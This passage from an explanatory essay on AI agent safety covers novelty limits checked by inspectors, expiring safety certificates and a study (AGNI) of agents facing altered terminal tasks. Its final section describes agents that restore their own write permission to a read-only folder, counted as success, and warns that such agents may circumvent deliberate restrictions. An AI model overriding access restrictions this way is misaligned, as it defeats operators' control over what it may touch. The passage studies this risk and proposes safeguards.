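These limits can have very different effects on the block floor. Suppose an inspector has approved one layout of the four blocks, with the fire exit clear. If every later layout may differ from the approved one by at most one block, the agent can make only 84 others. Four of these have a block in front of the exit, and the inspector can forbid them. If each layout may instead differ by one block from the previous one, the agent can reach any of the 12,650 layouts in four changes or fewer.

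Requiring an agent to stay close to an approved example makes its options easy to list, but it also rules out anything very different, however useful. Limiting only the size of each change lets the agent go anywhere eventually. It also gives inspectors time to check each new artifact, which helps only if they can recognise the dangerous ones.

Both methods also need a good measure of distance, because a program that deletes one file may differ by only a single character from a program that deletes every file. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could judge novelty and risk where nobody can write a formula, but those judgements can also be wrong.

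They argue more generally that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two always makes the third worse. They don't prove or measure this. A faster and more accurate checker could let a developer test more new artifacts without accepting more risk. The argument is more convincing if checking quality stays the same, since inspectors with a fixed amount of time must then accept fewer artifacts, simpler ones or more mistakes.

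### When a certificate expires

An inspector could use the risk estimate that Sheth and colleagues define to set an expiry date for a safety certificate. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 1, and the inspector estimates that an agent's risk will be 0.2 next week, 0.7 in three months and 1.5 in a year. The certificate could cover the first three months, and then the inspector would have to reassess the agent.

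This kind of expiry date is only as reliable as the estimates it is based on, and an estimate for next year is less reliable than one for next week. A cautious inspector would therefore renew the certificate early.

Freezing an agent and resetting its memory removes one reason for its certificate to expire, because no later versions appear. But the agent's surroundings still change, so the certificate should list the tools, data and users that the inspector assumed, and lapse if any of them changes. Inspectors also have to watch for changes in the agent itself, as in Lenski's flasks, where bacteria evolved the ability to use citrate although their surroundings stayed the same.

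### Agents that have never met a change

Keeping surprises away from an agent may leave it unable to cope when one arrives. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested this with agents that carry out tasks by typing commands to a computer. Their program, AGNI, makes altered versions of such tasks in four steps:

1. Take a task that an agent has completed, and find something the agent took for granted, such as permission to write in a folder.
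2. Change that condition, but keep the instructions and the test of success the same.
3. Check that the original solution now fails and that a different one works.
4. Have a strong model, GPT-5.5, attempt the altered task several times, and keep the task only if the model succeeds at least once.

Singh and colleagues gave the original and altered tasks to seven language models without telling them what had changed. The average success rate fell from 84% to 53% on one set of tasks, from 64% to 38% on another and from 56% to 40% on a third. Models that scored higher on the original tasks did not always score higher on the altered ones. In the first set, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4% to 74.2%.

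When the researchers added a description of the change to the instructions, the models recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance on that set. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing about the change in advance, though the altered tasks were also somewhat harder in themselves. Noticing the change during the task often wasn't enough. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%.

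The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on different mixtures of 8,000 tasks each. The next table shows its success rates on tasks it had not trained on.

| Training tasks | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half original, half altered versions of different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Half original, half altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |

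Training only on original tasks made the model much better at familiar work but hardly helped it handle changes. Replacing half of those tasks with altered ones more than doubled its success at handling changes, with almost no loss on familiar work. On a harder set of tasks, the improvement was small, from 2.7% to at most 5.0%.

This is the closest available measurement of what an agent loses if its environment never changes unexpectedly, but it measures the effect of withholding changes during training, not during deployment. Singh and colleagues also point out that they tested single, carefully chosen changes in fairly simple tasks, so the results may not carry over to long projects or to several changes at once. Because AGNI kept only changes that broke a working solution, the results show how badly agents do when such a change happens but don't measure how often one happens in ordinary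 use.

A developer can avoid much of this loss by training an agent in a varied environment and deploying it in a restricted one. The refund agent could practise on claims with missing dates, contradictory records and a broken timetable service, even if it had only 60 replies to choose from once deployed.

### An obstacle or a restriction

Training an agent to deal with changes creates another problem for withholding. Singh and colleagues give the example of an agent that expects to save its work in a folder that has become read-only. They count the adaptation as successful if the agent restores its own write permission and finishes the task. In a real company, somebody may have made the folder read-only on purpose, and an agent that has learned to work round obstacles may work round that restriction too.

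The agent can't always tell a faulty setting from a deliberate one, because both can produce the same error message. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by breaking a rule. They suggest building environments with forbidden but tempting resources, to test whether agents respect the limits on their access. They haven't yet reported results from such a test.

An operator can meanwhile run the agent from an account that cannot change permissions, so that the restriction holds whether or not the agent recognises it. The agent also needs something useful to do when it is stuck. The refund agent, for example, can pass a claim to a member of staff, who can find out whether the problem is a fault or a rule. The railway then needs enough staff to handle these claims. If the agent passes on 3% of 10,000 daily claims, staff will have 300 to deal with each day, and many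 more on the day the timetable service fails.
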